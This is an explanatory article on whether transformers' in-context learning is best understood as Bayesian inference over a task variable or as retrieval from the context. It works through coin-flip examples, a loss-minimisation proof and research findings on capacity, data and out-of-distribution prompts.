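# Transformers as Bayesian learners of a task, and where retrieval explains their predictions better

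## Predicting the next token, learning from a prompt, and Bayes' rule

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and gives a probability to every symbol that could come next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use it. After training, such a model can often do a task when given a few examples in its input, without any change to its internal settings.

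One explanation treats the model as a Bayesian learner. The input is evidence about which task is at hand, and the prediction averages over the tasks that remain plausible. Other predictions seem to have a simpler and better explanation, which is that the model finds one earlier sentence and takes the answer from it. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), presents Bayesian inference alongside competing theories based on internal circuits, regression, and gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error that also trains the network.

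### Tokens, loss and context

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The English-German vocabulary of Vaswani and colleagues had about 37,000 tokens. Some models split even a common word like "tails" into two tokens, as Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) report in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*.

The tokens that precede a prediction are its context, and the part of the context that a user supplies is the prompt. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates next-token prediction with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network scores "all" at 1.2, "the" at 0.9, "your" at 0.1 and "that" at −0.5. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all four, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.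 To write text, the system draws a word with these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix how it computes, so as to lower the log loss. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came. If "all" comes next in the toy example, the loss is −log₂ 0.44, or 1.18 bits; if "that" comes, it is 3.64 bits. A correct forecast made with certainty costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability of the actual token approaches zero. (Chatbots go through further training on instructions and human preferences, but next-token prediction comes first.)

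Arithmetic coding turns any next-token predictor into a file compressor, and *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) shows that the compressed file takes up almost exactly as many bits as the predictor's total log loss in bits. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, used this to compare 80 models on text from July 2026, which was too recent for most of them to have been trained on. Gemma-4-31B was the best of the 25 models in their main comparison, with an average compressed size of 6.00% of the original, or about half a bit per byte.

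They also measured how the loss changes through a document. On scientific papers, the compressed size for one mid-sized model, Qwen3-8B-Base, was 1.70 percentage points lower between 16 and 32 kilobytes into a paper than in its second kilobyte. The weights are the same at both places, and only the amount of the paper already in the model's context differs.

### Learning without changing the weights

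Brown, Mann and colleagues popularised the term "in-context learning" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It means doing a task from examples or information in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights. They typically gave it 10 to 100 worked examples of a task, followed by a new case.

They described this as the inner part of meta-learning, which means training a system across many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. The outer part is ordinary training, which changes the weights over many sequences. The inner part happens within a single sequence, in the activations, which are the temporary numbers the network computes from its context. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes the outer part as a loop that clears the context, draws a task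 at random, generates a sequence from that task, adjusts the weights slightly to lower the log loss on the sequence, and repeats.

Nobody explicitly draws tasks like this when training a language model on web text, but the documents are thought to supply them implicitly. Each has its own subject, format and author, and a model that works these out early should predict the rest of the document better. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training, and their term covers both.

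### Attention

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and revises these vectors layer by layer. Attention carries information from one position to another. For the position where it needs a prediction, the network computes a vector called a query. For each position it can use information from, it computes two more vectors, a key and a value. Each key's score is its dot product with the query, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

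Suppose the context is three coin flips: heads, heads, tails. Let the value be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let the keys simply mark the positions: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Three different queries then give three quite different outputs. (Vaswani and colleagues also divide the scores by a constant, which the example leaves out.)

| Query | Scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
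| (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 0.212, 0.212, 0.576 | 0.424 |
| (0, 0, 6) | 0, 0, 6 | 0.0025, 0.0025, 0.995 | 0.005 |

With equal weights the output is the average of the values, here the share of heads. Multiply it by the number of flips and you have the count: two heads. Which flips they were has gone. With one weight near 1, the output is very nearly the value of the third flip alone, and the other two hardly touch it. This second use is retrieval, the finding of particular earlier tokens by their content. (The keys above mark positions to keep the arithmetic short; in a trained network they can equally encode a name or a topic.)

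Retrieval gets harder as the context grows. Against a thousand other items with score 0, an item with score 6 gets a weight of only about 0.29, and it needs a score of around 12 to get back to 0.99. In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) proved that, in general, attention returns something close to the mean of everything stored when no key stands out, and a single item when its key is well separated from the others, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. Between these extremes, attention averages over a group of similar items. In the trained transformers they examined, the first layers mostly averaged over everything and the higher layers over smaller groups.

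A weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so Vaswani and colleagues add a code for each token's position to its vector. Each layer also runs several attention computations, called heads, side by side (eight in the original), so a single layer can average and look up at the same time.

### Bayes' rule with two coins

Someone picks one of two coins with equal probability and flips it repeatedly. One coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Genewein and colleagues use this pair in their experiments. The bias of the chosen coin is the task variable θ, an unobserved quantity that is drawn once per sequence and determines how that sequence's tokens are generated.

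The flips come up heads, heads, tails. Bayes' rule multiplies each coin's prior probability (its probability before any flips) by the probability of these flips given that coin, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

- For θ = 0.8: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.064
- For θ = 0.2: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016

The total is 0.08, so the probability that θ is 0.8 has risen from 0.5 to 0.064/0.08 = 0.8. The updated probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, are the posterior. The forecast for the next flip is the average of the two values of θ, weighted by the posterior: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This average is called the posterior predictive. It is closer to 0.5 than the forecast of 0.8 we would get by using only the likelier coin.

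Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four, and every tail divides them by four, so the posterior depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. Equal-weight attention averages the flips, and this average and the number of flips together determine the difference. For example, an average of 0.667 over three flips means two heads and one tail, which gives odds of four to one.

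The Bayesian forecaster does rather badly on this particular sequence. It gives the three flips a joint probability of 0.08, a log loss of 3.64 bits, while always predicting fifty-fifty would give a loss of 3 bits. Its loss is higher because it gave a low probability to a tail after two heads. Over all eight possible sequences, weighted by how often they occur, its average loss is 2.76 bits, against 3 for fifty-fifty. No forecaster that starts without knowing which coin it is can achieve a lower average loss, so training by log loss pushes a network towards the posterior predictive.

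The answer also depends on the prior. If θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, the predicted probability of heads is (1 + number of heads)/(2 + number of flips). After heads, heads, tails, that is 0.6 instead of 0.68.

That dependence makes it hard to judge whether a language model's coin-flip forecasts are right, since nobody knows what prior its training text implies. Gupta and colleagues found that every model they tried favoured heads before seeing any flips. When they told models without instruction training the coin's bias, it made little difference, and the models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80%. Showing them actual flips worked much better. When the coin's bias switched from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through a hundred flips, a version of Bayes' rule that gradually discounts older flips fitted the models best. It is debatable whether this discounting is an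 error, because it is sensible if coins can change, and the plain rule assumes they can't.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) got a less positive result. They adapted a 1960s psychology experiment in which people watched poker chips being drawn from one of two bags and judged which bag it was. The new version used coins instead of bags, with up to a hundred flips. The seven models tested (3 to 70 billion weights, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families) usually moved their estimates in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models stayed too near the middle, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. An unusual prior is a less plausible explanation here, because most priors have little influence after dozens of flips. A cleaner test needs a network whose training tasks the experimenter chose, so that the correct posterior is known exactly.

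### Two prompts

Coins are a long way from language. Two short prompts will stand in for the kinds of text on which the Bayesian account and the retrieval account have to prove themselves. The first lists eight English words with their French translations and ends with a ninth word:

> dog: chien
> house: maison
> bread: pain
> water: eau
> table: table
> tree: arbre
> night: nuit
> milk: lait
> window:

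The second is a passage of six sentences and a question:

> Tom lives in Oslo. Maria lives in Cairo. Joe lives in Delhi. Ann lives in Lima. Ruth lives in Perth. Sam lives in Quebec. Where does Ann live?

The translation prompt is much like the coin example. The task variable is something like "give the French for the English word", and each pair provides evidence about it, as each flip did for the coin. The fifth pair alone would fit the task of copying the word just as well, but the other seven rule that out. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes the examples in such prompts as sharpening a posterior over a hidden concept that the model acquired in training, with the inputs, outputs and layout all contributing evidence. The task would still be clear if any one pair were removed. The answer, "fenêtre", isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from the model's weights.

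In the passage, by contrast, the answer is in the text, and no amount of training could have told the model where this Ann lives. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied passages of this form, such as one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand and then asks for Bob's city. They point out that the link between person and place has to be in the activations, since it exists only in the context. The answer depends only on the sentence about Ann, so removing any of the other five changes nothing. Averaging over the six sentences would not help, whereas one attention weight near 1 on the right sentence would be nearly enough.

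*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) applies the term "in-context learning" wherever context lowers the loss on later predictions in a non-trivial way. Both prompts meet this broad definition. The paper places few-shot translation and the linking of attributes to entities on a single spectrum, and suggests that the first may have its roots in simpler language processing like the second. But the underlying computations could still be quite different, so the two prompts may need different kinds of explanation.

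## Why training on many tasks leads to a posterior over the task

Suppose someone plays the two-coin game a million times, choosing a coin afresh each time. About 80,000 of the sequences begin heads, heads, tails. Of these, 64,000 come from the 0.8 coin and 16,000 from the 0.2 coin. The next flip is a head in 51,200 of the sequences from the 0.8 coin and 3,200 of those from the 0.2 coin, or 68% overall. Counting gives the same forecast as Bayes' rule. A network trained on these sequences is never told which coin produced each one, but it has to forecast 0.68 to match what happens after heads, heads, tails.

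Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, gave the argument for meta-learning in general.

### The predictor with the least expected loss

Let P(θ) be the prior probability of task θ, and P(x | θ) the probability that this task produces the sequence x. Anyone who sees only the sequences meets x with probability

P(x) = Σ P(θ) P(x | θ),

where the sum runs over all tasks. This is the mixture distribution. A next-token predictor also gives each sequence a probability, Q(x), which is the product of its forecasts for the successive tokens. Its log losses on those tokens add up to −log₂ Q(x), so its expected loss is Σ P(x) log₂ (1/Q(x)), summed over all sequences. The task variable has dropped out of this expression, which splits into two parts:

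Σ P(x) log₂ (1/Q(x)) = Σ P(x) log₂ (1/P(x)) + Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the sequences. It doesn't contain Q, so training can't change it. The other sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode sequences drawn from P when using Q instead of P.

The KL divergence is never negative. For any positive number z, the natural logarithm of z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. We can set z = Q(x)/P(x), multiply both sides by P(x) and sum over the sequences that can occur. The left side is then minus the KL divergence (in different units), and the right side is the total of Q minus the total of P, which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. The divergence is therefore at least 0, and it equals 0 only if Q(x) = P(x) for every sequence that can occur, so the best predictor is the mixture itself.

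It remains to turn the mixture into a forecast for one token. The probability of the next token given the context is P(context and token) divided by P(context). Writing the numerator as a sum over tasks gives

P(token | context) = Σ [P(θ) P(context | θ) / P(context)] × P(token | context, θ).

By Bayes' rule, the expression in square brackets is the posterior probability of θ, so the sum is the posterior predictive, which completes the proof.

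For three flips in the two-coin game, the entropy is 2.76 bits, and three forecasters compare like this:

| Forecaster | Average loss (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always fifty-fifty | 3.00 | 0.24 |
| Uses only the likelier coin (fifty-fifty on a tie) | 2.82 | 0.06 |
| Posterior predictive | 2.76 | 0 |

Without knowing which coin is in play, even the best forecaster loses 2.76 bits on average. A forecaster who knew the coin would still lose 2.17 bits, because the flips are random, so not knowing the coin adds 0.59 bits. This added loss never exceeds one bit in total, however long the game goes on, because the mixture gives every sequence at least half the probability that the true coin gives it. Ortega and colleagues state the general bound as −log P(θ) for the true task θ, so the added loss can be larger for a task with a low prior probability.

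### Data, capacity and optimisation

The proof does not refer to transformers. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) point out in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that it defines the best function but does not show whether a given architecture can represent or learn it. Genewein and colleagues state the result for a sufficiently expressive network whose training fully converges. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) adds that the generalisation error must be negligible, which in effect requires enough data.

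The amount of training data matters because the sums above run over all possible sequences, while training uses only a sample. A hundred flips can come out in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, so practically every training sequence of that length is unique. A predictor that memorised the sample would have the lowest loss on it. Once the context was long enough to identify a training sequence, this predictor would forecast the rest with certainty, but it would be useless on a new sequence.

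Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, bound how far a trained model can be from the ideal. They use squared error, for which the ideal prediction is the mean of the posterior predictive, and a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention. For N training prompts of p examples each, the bound has one term for the network's limited capacity and two for limited data. Up to logarithmic factors, the data terms are m/(pN) and 1/N, where m is the number of features the network computes. Longer prompts shrink only the m/(pN) term, so they can't fully replace more tasks.

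Without enough capacity, the KL divergence can't reach zero. Training can at best find the closest forecaster that the network is able to compute, and this need not be the posterior predictive for any prior at all. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, built a demanding case. Each of 16 symbols stood for a hidden pair, whose two members changed independently of each other, and the assignment of symbols to pairs was new in every sequence. They measured each forecaster's extra loss per token, compared with someone who knew the source, after 1,024 tokens:

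| Forecaster | Extra loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian, aware that the pairs exist | 0.038 |
| Bayesian, ignoring the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.143, 0.134 |
| Eight-layer transformers, more training (two runs) | 0.040, 0.040 |

The two-layer networks apparently gained nothing from the hidden structure. The eight-layer networks learned it, but they also had four times as many training sequences, so these figures alone don't separate the effect of capacity from that of training.

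Averaging over many plausible tasks is hard for a transformer, even when it is provably optimal, and adding weights doesn't always help. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) reports that transformers of every size tested performed poorly when many tasks remained plausible. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a similar trend for a ten-layer transformer, which approximated the Bayesian prediction less well as the number of dimensions and of mixture components rose.

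Training can also end before a network becomes Bayes-optimal. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) showed that Bayes-optimal predictors are fixed points of meta-training, so further training doesn't change them. But a network that starts elsewhere may take a long time to reach one. *A Bayesian perspective on the role of epistemic uncertainty for delayed generalization* (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026) studied a transformer that had to infer a hidden rule of modular arithmetic from examples. In such tasks, a network can switch abruptly from memorising to generalising, and only after prolonged training, so the same network can look Bayesian or not depending on when someone tests it.

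### Prompts from outside the training distribution

The remaining premise is that the test prompts come from the training distribution. This premise fails most often in practice, and more data or a bigger network doesn't fix that. The proof showed that Q must equal P on every sequence that can occur under the training distribution. Q can be anything on sequences that can't occur, and it can be nearly anything on very rare ones while barely increasing the expected loss.

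In an undated note, *A Research Question*, Ferenc Huszár asks what happens when a model is trained on two kinds of sequence, in which one symbol makes up 2/3 or 1/3 of the total, and then given one where the share is 1/2. The same difficulty arises if a forecaster who expects a coin with bias 0.8 or 0.2 sees a fair coin instead. After a hundred flips, the numbers of heads and tails are equal about 8% of the time. Otherwise they differ by at least two, and Bayes' rule puts at least 94% on one of the two biased coins. The forecaster then predicts close to 0.8 or 0.2 and loses about 1.32 bits a flip. Exact Bayesian inference does worse here than never updating, which would mean forecasting 0.5 every time and losing only 1 bit a flip.

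A trained network might make this mistake, avoid it, or do something else. About one in 60 billion training sequences of a hundred flips has exactly fifty heads, so the network's behaviour on such sequences has practically no effect on its training loss.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this freedom in *Position* with a toy language. Every string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so a prompt like "abaa" can't be completed correctly. Transformers still made the numbers of a's and b's match 43.7% of the time. Networks given an extra training signal, either helpful or harmful, reached the same test loss but followed the counting rule at very different rates, so the loss can't account for the difference.

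Bayesian behaviour sometimes carries over anyway. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on symbols that each stood for a fixed pair, then shuffled which symbol stood for which pair at test time. In one version of the test, a Bayesian forecaster that still assumed the old meanings lost 2.30 bits per token more than one that knew the source. The transformer lost 2.31 bits more, so it reproduced the Bayesian forecaster's error.

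But when Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) followed up on Huszár's question in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, they found that transformers were less prone than exact Bayesian inference to settle on a single component of the mixture. Some of their networks also generalised sensibly where the posterior was undefined.

In an earlier example, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022, *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*) trained a transformer on noiseless linear functions of 20 inputs, then added noise to the test examples. No linear function exactly fits more than 20 noisy examples, so they rule out every task in the training prior and the posterior is undefined. The transformer's error still stayed close to that of ordinary least squares, which finds the linear function with the smallest squared error on the examples.

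Language models can face this problem with instructions. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a speaker of Indian English who writes "revert" to mean "reply". If the training text never used the word this way, this usage has zero probability under the intended task. Bayes' rule multiplies by that zero, so the task's posterior probability stays at zero however many worked examples follow. The paper proves that examples can still lead the network to the intended task if the way it extends its reading of the instruction amounts to a fixed, finite penalty on that task. This is an assumption about the network, because the training distribution doesn't determine the penalty.

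### What it means to call a trained model Bayesian

The proof shows that the ideal predictor is Bayesian. People often call a trained model Bayesian too. They may mean only that its outputs match the posterior predictive, or also that its internal activations represent the posterior. The claim about outputs needs evidence beyond the proof, and the stronger claim needs evidence about the activations as well.

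Whether a transformer's predictions match the Bayesian ones has to be measured, and Feder and Urbanke found a close match at every sequence length for a small transformer trained on the 0.8 and 0.2 coins. Agarwal and colleagues mainly compare entropies, which measure how uncertain the model and the exact posterior are at each position. They note that equal entropies don't guarantee equal forecasts, so they also check the KL divergence. For example, after heads, heads, tails, a model that gave 0.68 to tails instead of heads would have exactly the right uncertainty but the wrong prediction. Their claim is about the function from inputs to outputs, not about uncertainty over the network's own weights, which is what "Bayesian neural network" usually refers to.

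Even if a transformer's outputs match the Bayesian forecasts, that doesn't prove it has a posterior inside. For games of ten flips, a table with 1,023 entries, one for every possible context, could store the right forecasts, but looking up an entry involves no inference. *Bayes-filtered transformers* (Wei, 2025) similarly describes a transformer trained this way as Bayesian by construction in the idealised limit, even though it never explicitly represents a posterior.

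Finding the posterior in the activations can also be less impressive than it sounds. If p is the posterior probability of the 0.8 coin, the forecast for heads is 0.2 + 0.6p. The forecast therefore determines p, so we should expect to be able to recover p from the activations just before the output.

Evidence about how the network updates its state is more informative. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward, on runs of ten coin flips. Its memory states formed a grid much like the one a counter of heads and tails would form, and different orders of the same flips led to nearly the same point on it. Mikulik and colleagues showed that trained and Bayes-optimal agents can approximately simulate each other, which they took as a sign of shared computational structure.

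Both results suggest more than matching outputs. However, a count of heads and tails is enough to make the forecast, and whether that count represents the posterior is partly a matter of definition. Ortega and colleagues also caution that the training loss doesn't force a network to keep the smallest sufficient summary, and that different training runs can produce differently organised memories.

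### Three early choices of task variable

Ortega and colleagues placed few restrictions on θ. They assumed a countable set of possible tasks to keep the mathematics simple, and required the set to include the true task. A task could be a weighted die, or a computer program that prints a sequence, with shorter programs given higher prior probability. This generality suited their aim of showing that training can replace Bayesian calculations that nobody knows how to do directly.

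*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) uses the theorem to build prior-data fitted networks, which learn from artificial datasets. The training program draws a function from a prior, generates inputs and outputs from it, hides some of the outputs and trains a transformer to predict them from the rest. Here θ is the function, and the prior can be any that a computer can sample from. The functions may be as flexible as those from a Gaussian process, which describes smooth curves without limiting them to a fixed number of parameters.

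The network's predictions came very close to the exact answer when one was available for comparison. For problems without one, such as a Gaussian process whose smoothness is unknown, the network was more than 200 times faster than the standard approximations and came closer to the right distribution. It computes the prediction directly, without computing a posterior over functions. Müller and colleagues also left out the positional encodings, so the order of the examples can't affect the prediction, as it can in a language model.

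Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to text in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They modelled documents with hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes from step to step and each state produces a token. The task variable, which they call a concept, sets the probabilities of moving between states. In a collection of short biographies, for example, a name usually leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. A few-shot prompt might read "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". This prompt is improbable as a document because it jumps from a nationality to a new name, which real biographies rarely do.

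Their theorem compares the two effects. The tokens within each example are evidence for the right concept, while each join between examples may favour a wrong one. If, for every wrong concept, the evidence against it within an example outweighs the most that a join can favour it, the odds against the wrong concepts grow exponentially with the number of examples. The most probable answer then converges to the correct one. Longer examples help because they supply more evidence per join.

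The theorem concerns an ideal predictor, one that has fitted the training distribution exactly. Xie and colleagues also trained real networks on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but not when the training documents came from a single concept or when the test prompts came from concepts absent from training.

One of their side results turned out to be important, though they couldn't fully explain it at the time. On one version of the data, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out documents, 1.33, and accuracies on prompts of 81% and 85%, with overlapping margins of error. A recurrent network had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but an accuracy of 96%.

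Reizinger and colleagues later proved that, in this setting, a low loss doesn't guarantee in-context learning. However small a KL divergence we choose, some distribution is that close to the mixture but gives the wrong answer to a sufficiently long few-shot prompt. Such prompts are so rare among documents that getting them wrong barely increases the loss.

Wakayama and Suzuki loosened the assumptions on θ and on the fit. They used several families of regression functions instead of hidden Markov models, and their finite-data bound instead of assuming an exact fit. In their model, the extra error from not knowing which family the function comes from also falls exponentially with the number of examples.

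*Pre-training and in-context learning IS Bayesian inference a la De Finetti* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) goes furthest, because it doesn't name θ. It starts from exchangeable sequences, whose probability is the same in every order, and treats the model's forecasts of later observations as its beliefs about the environment.

### One distribution, many task variables

The proof uses only P(x), the distribution over sequences, and assumes nothing else about how the sequences arose. Any such distribution can be written as a mixture over θ, usually in many ways, and the best predictor is the posterior predictive for every one of these mixtures. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether θ is a coin, a program, a curve or nothing in particular.

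We can also describe three flips from the two-coin game without coins, using eight tasks that each produce a different fixed sequence. The tasks for three heads and three tails have prior probability 0.26 each, and the other six have 0.08 each. After two heads, only the tasks for heads-heads-heads and heads-heads-tails remain possible, so the forecast for another head is 0.26/(0.26 + 0.08), or 0.76. The coins give the same forecast after this and every other context. If θ can be chosen freely enough, even looking up where Ann lives could count as inference about a task.

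The two descriptions make identical forecasts, but they differ greatly in size. The coin has two possible values however long the game lasts, and a single running count is enough to track it. The list of fixed sequences doubles in length with every flip, and tracking which ones remain possible requires remembering the entire context.

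## What it means for the task variable to have a fixed dimension

A task variable θ has a fixed dimension if the number of coordinates needed to describe it does not grow with context length. A coin's bias is one coordinate whether we see three flips or three million. If we instead describe the flips by a fixed sequence, θ gains a coordinate with every flip.

When θ has a fixed dimension, the context usually has a short sufficient statistic, which is a summary that gives the same posterior over θ as the full context. In the two-coin game, the number of heads minus the number of tails is sufficient. The full context is trivially sufficient too, so the important property is how much shorter the summary can be. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) uses a related notion, predictive sufficiency, which requires only that the summary give the same forecast of the next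 token as the full context.

### Three sources and their summaries

A coin's unknown bias θ can be given a Beta prior, with density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1), where a and b set its centre and spread. A sequence with h heads and t tails has probability θ^h × (1−θ)^t, whatever the order. The product of the two is proportional to θ^(a+h−1) × (1−θ)^(b+t−1), which is another Beta density, with a+h in place of a and b+t in place of b. The forecast for heads is (a+h)/(a+b+h+t), so for any given prior it depends on the flips only through the two counts, h and t. With a = b = 1, every bias is equally likely under the prior, and heads, heads, tails gives the 0.6 found earlier. With a = 2 and b = 8, a prior that favours tails, the same flips give 0.31.

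In linear regression with 20 weights, each example has 20 inputs x and an output y, which is the weighted sum w·x plus noise of known variance. With Gaussian noise, the context affects the posterior over w only through the total squared error:

Σ(y − w·x)² = Σy² − 2w·(Σyx) + wᵀ(Σxxᵀ)w

The term Σy² doesn't contain w, so it cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the posterior. The vector Σyx has 20 entries. The table Σxxᵀ, which holds the summed products of every pair of inputs, has 400 entries, but only 210 are distinct because it is symmetric (20 on the diagonal and 190 on one side of it). The summary therefore has 230 numbers. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby use the same decomposition in *Predictability, complexity and learning* for any function that is a weighted sum of known functions. Each example has 21 numbers, so the summary is shorter than the data from the eleventh example on. After 1,000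 examples it replaces 21,000 numbers, and a new example only adds its own products to the running sums.

The last source uses the coins with biases 0.8 and 0.2 again, but after each flip someone swaps the coin for the other one with probability 0.1. This is a small hidden Markov model with known parameters, whose hidden state is the coin in use. The forecaster keeps a belief vector, the probability of each state for the next flip. After each flip, it updates the vector by Bayes' rule and then allows for a swap. One head moves the belief in the 0.8 coin from 0.5 to 0.8, and the possible swap lowers it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. After heads, heads, tails, the belief is 0.55 and the forecast for heads is 0.53. After tails, heads, heads, they are 0.77 and 0.66. The order of the flips affects the forecast, but the summary is still a single number, the belief in the 0.8 coin.

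Strictly speaking, this source has no task variable, because the hidden state keeps changing after the sequence starts. The belief vector is sufficient to predict the next flip but not to work out which coin produced each earlier flip. If the parameters are also unknown, as in the artificial documents of Xie and colleagues, the forecaster needs a belief vector for each concept and a posterior over the concepts.

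All three forecasters have the form that Mikulik and colleagues describe, in which one function updates a stored state after each observation and another turns the state into a forecast.

### How the information grows

Only some of the bits in a summary are worth keeping. Suppose every bias θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After 1,000 flips, all counts of heads from 0 to 1,000 are then equally likely, so recording the count takes log₂ 1,001 = 9.97 bits. Much of that is chance, since even someone who knew θ couldn't predict the exact count. Given θ, the count's entropy is about ½ log₂(2πe × 1,000 × θ(1−θ)) by the bell-curve approximation, which averages 7.03 − 1.44 = 5.59 bits over θ. The remaining 4.4 bits are information about the bias. This is the mutual information between the flips and θ, the average reduction in uncertainty about one from seeing the other. A forecaster who remembered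 the count only to within ten or so would predict almost as well.

In general, learning a θ with d coordinates from n observations takes about (d/2) log₂ n bits. The uncertainty about each coordinate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so locating it within its original range takes about log₂ √n, or ½ log₂ n, bits. Bialek and colleagues derive this term for regression by averaging the likelihood over all possible weights. The term leaves out a constant that depends on the prior and the noise. For the uniform coin, ½ log₂ 1,000 is 4.98 and the constant is −0.60, so the total is again 4.4 bits. The rule requires θ to be regular, meaning roughly that forecasts change smoothly with θ and that any two values of θ can be told apart with enough data.

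Facts are different. Suppose a context gives the home city of 1,000 people, and each is equally likely to live in any of 256 cities. Each fact carries log₂ 256 = 8 bits, and none helps predict another. If a later question may be about anyone on the list, all 8,000 bits are worth keeping.

| Source | Summary | Useful bits after 1,000 observations | Added by 1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins, with swaps | One belief | At most 1 | Almost 0 |
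| Coin with any bias | Two counts | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Regression, 20 weights | 230 numbers | About 100, plus a constant | 10 |
| Independent facts | The whole list | 8,000 | 8,000 |

The mutual information is also the total extra loss from not knowing θ. Ortega and colleagues bound this loss by −log P(θ), but their bound doesn't carry over to a continuous θ, where any exact value has probability zero. The total then grows without limit, though slowly. The nth observation adds about 0.72 × d/n bits, so on the thousandth flip, a forecaster who still has to learn the bias loses only 0.0007 bits more than one who knows it.

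Bialek and colleagues simulated chains of a billion binary symbols, where each symbol tends to agree or disagree with others. They showed three ways that the information useful for prediction can depend on the length of the sequence observed. When the interaction between neighbours had a fixed strength, only the latest symbol mattered for prediction, and the information stayed constant. When they redrew the strength at random every 400,000 symbols, there was one number to learn, and the information grew as the logarithm of the length. When distant symbols also interacted, there were many strengths to learn, and the information grew as a power of the length.

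### Why a short summary helps

A short summary lets us check the Bayesian account. For a network trained on regression with 20 weights, we know to look for the 230 sums or an equivalent. We also know how quickly its extra loss should fall, and that it could discard the individual examples and predict just as well. Saying that the network averages over every function compatible with the prompt would be equally true, but would give us much less to look for.

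Zhang and colleagues looked for such summaries in small three-layer transformers. They used probes, simple models trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. For sequences of numbers drawn from a bell curve with unknown mean and spread, a probe recovered both sufficient statistics well from the network's final vector at the last position. From the vector at the tenth number, a probe could recover that number almost perfectly but the earlier nine only roughly, although the vector had 128 entries, ample room for all ten. This is consistent with the network compressing its context, but the evidence is limited because a transformer also keeps the keys and values of every earlier position, so a number missing from one vector may still be available to the network.

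For a hidden Markov model with four states, the probe identified the most likely next state in 91% of cases. A comparison probe targeted the next state on the single most probable path through the whole sequence, which is related but isn't the quantity needed for prediction. It was right in only 60% of cases.

### Hard cases

Suppose a secret code replaces each of 20 symbols with one of the same 20, never using a replacement twice, and the prompt lists symbols with their replacements. The task variable is the code, and its dimension is fixed because a table with 20 entries describes any such code. There are 20! codes, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so identifying one takes log₂ 20!, or about 61 bits. If the symbols in the prompt are chosen at random, it takes about 52 pairs on average to see 19 different symbols. The last replacement then follows by elimination, so later pairs add no information about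 the code.

Before that point, the summary is just the list of distinct pairs seen so far, and the Bayesian forecast for a symbol already seen is the replacement it was paired with. In a short prompt, optimal inference about θ is therefore the same as lookup, even though θ has a fixed dimension. Inference can be distinguished from retrieval only if the context is also long compared with θ.

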